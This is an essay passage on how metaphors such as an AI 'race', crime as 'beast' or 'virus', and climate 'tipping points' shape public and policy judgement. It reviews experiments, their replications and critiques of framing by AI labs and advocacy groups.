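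In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could itself encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They suggested using descriptions that favour cooperation. A 2019 Carnegie Endowment commentary took China's military use of AI seriously but called the "arms race" framing "both wrong and counterproductive", and recommended a mix of competition and cooperation. *Mainframes*, a study of such language by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, adds that a perceived arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety and misjudge each other.

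According to Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, leading laboratories and their investors moved from optimistic messages about benefiting humanity to describing AI as a contest that one side must lose. The new message helps them win government support, but it gives China a reason to join a risky race. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks talk of a race is pushing both countries further into mistrust. McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, examines the anti-Chinese racial rhetoric that accompanies it.

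Even a small loss of trust can change the best decision. In Grace's two-player game with a 50% chance of disaster, a player should refrain from building only if at least 80% confident that the rival will refrain too. If talk of a race lowers that confidence from 85% to 75%, the player should build. If the risk is low enough, however, each player does better by building, and avoiding talk of a race wouldn't change that.

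These writers offer good reasons to expect race language to cause harm, but they don't measure how much. Governments that already want to compete will talk about a race, so the language may be partly a result of the policy. In a survey experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all but one of the messages about an AI arms race did little to change Americans' preferences. The exception reduced agreement with more investment in military AI by 27%.

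### Do metaphors change people's judgement?

The best-known evidence that metaphors affect debate comes from experiments about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, but the crime figures were identical. Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% said the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

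In a second experiment, changing a single word had almost the same effect. Thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor had no effect. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group chose to investigate the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group, but this difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next.

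Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect. They added a neutral report that called crime a "problem", and in two of their four experiments they asked people for their views before they read the report as well as after. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever word the report used. The largest experiment had 1,026 participants, enough for a good chance of detecting even a small effect.

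Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the possible answers, neighbourhood watch schemes, differently. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated these schemes at 59 in 2011 but at 37 in 2014. When they counted this answer as reform, the expected effect appeared in data from Steen's largest experiment and a new one of their own. Under the old coding, the effect was reversed. They then ran a simpler test in which people chose between more police patrols and better education.

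| Test | Favoured enforcement after "beast" | After "virus" | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, repeated metaphor | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment | 53% | 55% | −2 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, recoded answers | 34% | 30% | 4 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two choices | 61% | 53% | 8 |

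The recoded result is weak evidence, because researchers who reclassify answers after seeing the data can easily find an effect that isn't there. The test with two choices avoids this problem. In it, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose more patrols, a gap of 22 percentage points, and the metaphor made about a third as much difference. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported effects larger than the difference between the parties.

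In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) call their study of 115 people a successful replication, but they tested for an effect in only one direction and left out answers that mixed enforcement with reform. When they included the mixed answers, as in the original method, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A metaphor probably shifts some people's judgement, but much less than the first experiments suggested.

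### Tests with AI

Tests of AI language have mostly looked at words that make AI sound human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read several pages about AI. Some read that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The difference in wording had little or no effect on views about losing control of AI, losing jobs to it or testing it for safety.

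A separate group read articles warning of catastrophe, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, and their views changed substantially after a single session. These articles made different claims as well as using different words, which suggests that what people are told about AI matters more than whether the text makes it sound human. Hou and colleagues didn't test "race" or "explosion", and they accept that years of exposure to such language might have effects that don't appear in one session.

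People also have their own metaphors for AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected more than 12,000 from the public over 12 months and found 20 dominant ones, including "tool" and "thief". Someone who thinks of AI as a thief may already have strong views about regulation, whatever metaphor a politician uses.

Metaphors may influence law more than public opinion, because lawyers often reason by analogy. Matthijs Maas's 2023 review, *AI is Like…*, lists 55 analogies for AI and discusses what some of them imply for policy. It also describes cases where the choice of analogy affected how governments and courts regulated the internet. An analogy can influence even officials who are not easily swayed by a single word, because it determines which existing rules look relevant. An official who thinks of AI as a medicine will want trials before release, while one who thinks of it as a weapon will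 want export controls.

### The dispute over "tipping points"

Climate scientists have had a similar argument about their own vocabulary. In 2024, Robert Kopp and colleagues published *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* in Nature Climate Change. They argue that the term oversimplifies natural and human systems that change in very different ways, and that it leads people to confuse policy targets, such as limiting warming to 1.5 °C, with physical properties of the climate. They also argue that because real tipping points are uncertain and feel abstract, warnings about them convey urgency without giving people a useful basis for action. They want scientists to use more specific terms.

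Other scientists, including van Nes and Abrams and their colleagues, would keep the term but disagree about how strictly to define it. Abrams and colleagues also treat poorly mapped thresholds as a reason for precaution, whereas Kopp and colleagues doubt that such thresholds prompt people to act.

Results from the threshold games partly support both sides. Groups cooperated less when they didn't know where the threshold was, but in one experiment they still cooperated more than groups that faced no threshold. An uncertain threshold may therefore work better as a reason to act than as a target.

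People can just as easily confuse targets with physical thresholds in AI. Someone used to hearing about tipping points could take OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level to mean that AI itself had entered a new regime.

### Who seems to be in charge?

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared how three texts portray people's power over AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, describes an arms race towards an irreversible threshold and calls for a global "off switch". In his manifesto, Marc Andreessen expects free markets and technology to bring prosperity if governments don't interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present harms, expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities help direct research and can refuse harmful systems.

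Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three texts deterministic. They also find that each presents a critical juncture at which the future depends on the one kind of intervention its author recommends. They prefer rules that governments keep adjusting as they learn.

The charge of determinism is overstated. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics isn't a fatalist, and all three texts urge people to act. The point about critical junctures is stronger, because presenting two possible futures draws attention away from the ones in between. However, Oldenburg and Papyshev chose only one text to represent each camp, and they acknowledge that they can't show how such ideas reach policymakers.

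Eisikovits observes that AI companies have an obvious interest in people seeing the technology as inevitable, since they profit from its adoption. A school or company that believes AI is coming anyway has less reason to ask whether it needs the product. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. According to the study, such language can lock countries in, because once they have invested, they need the investment to pay off.

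Companies benefit from this belief, but that doesn't make it false. MIRI, which wants to stop superintelligence rather than sell it, also describes the present course as very hard to change. Eisikovits himself accepts that the argument has some force in national security, where rivals are already building AI weapons. His counterexample is the smartphone, which seemed a permanent part of childhood until American school districts began to ban it from schools. This shows that people can change how they use an established technology, but not that they could have prevented it.

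### When a metaphor helps

Metaphors make unfamiliar subjects easier to understand by drawing on what people already know, as *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* explains. The squealing microphone, for example, conveys a runaway loop much faster than an equation does.

A poor metaphor can spread a mistake quickly. National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast?* gives the example of the "evolutionary ladder", which makes evolution look like steady progress towards complexity. It also warns that a "war on cancer" can make any treatment short of a complete cure seem like a failure. The "race" metaphor has a similar fault, since an agreement that leaves both sides safer produces no winner.

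A metaphor is most useful when its parts correspond to things people can measure. Amodei's control rod was an imperfect comparison, but it led to the question of whether a wait lowers the reproduction number or only lengthens each cycle, which people can calculate. People can't calculate where the finish line is in the AI race until somebody says what the winner would have achieved.

People can also compare metaphors. In a later experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, participants who saw the beast and virus metaphors for crime side by side could work out which policies each one favoured. Someone considering a 90-day waiting period could likewise picture it in a race, where it gives rivals time to catch up, and in a reactor, where it gives the operators time to check the instruments.
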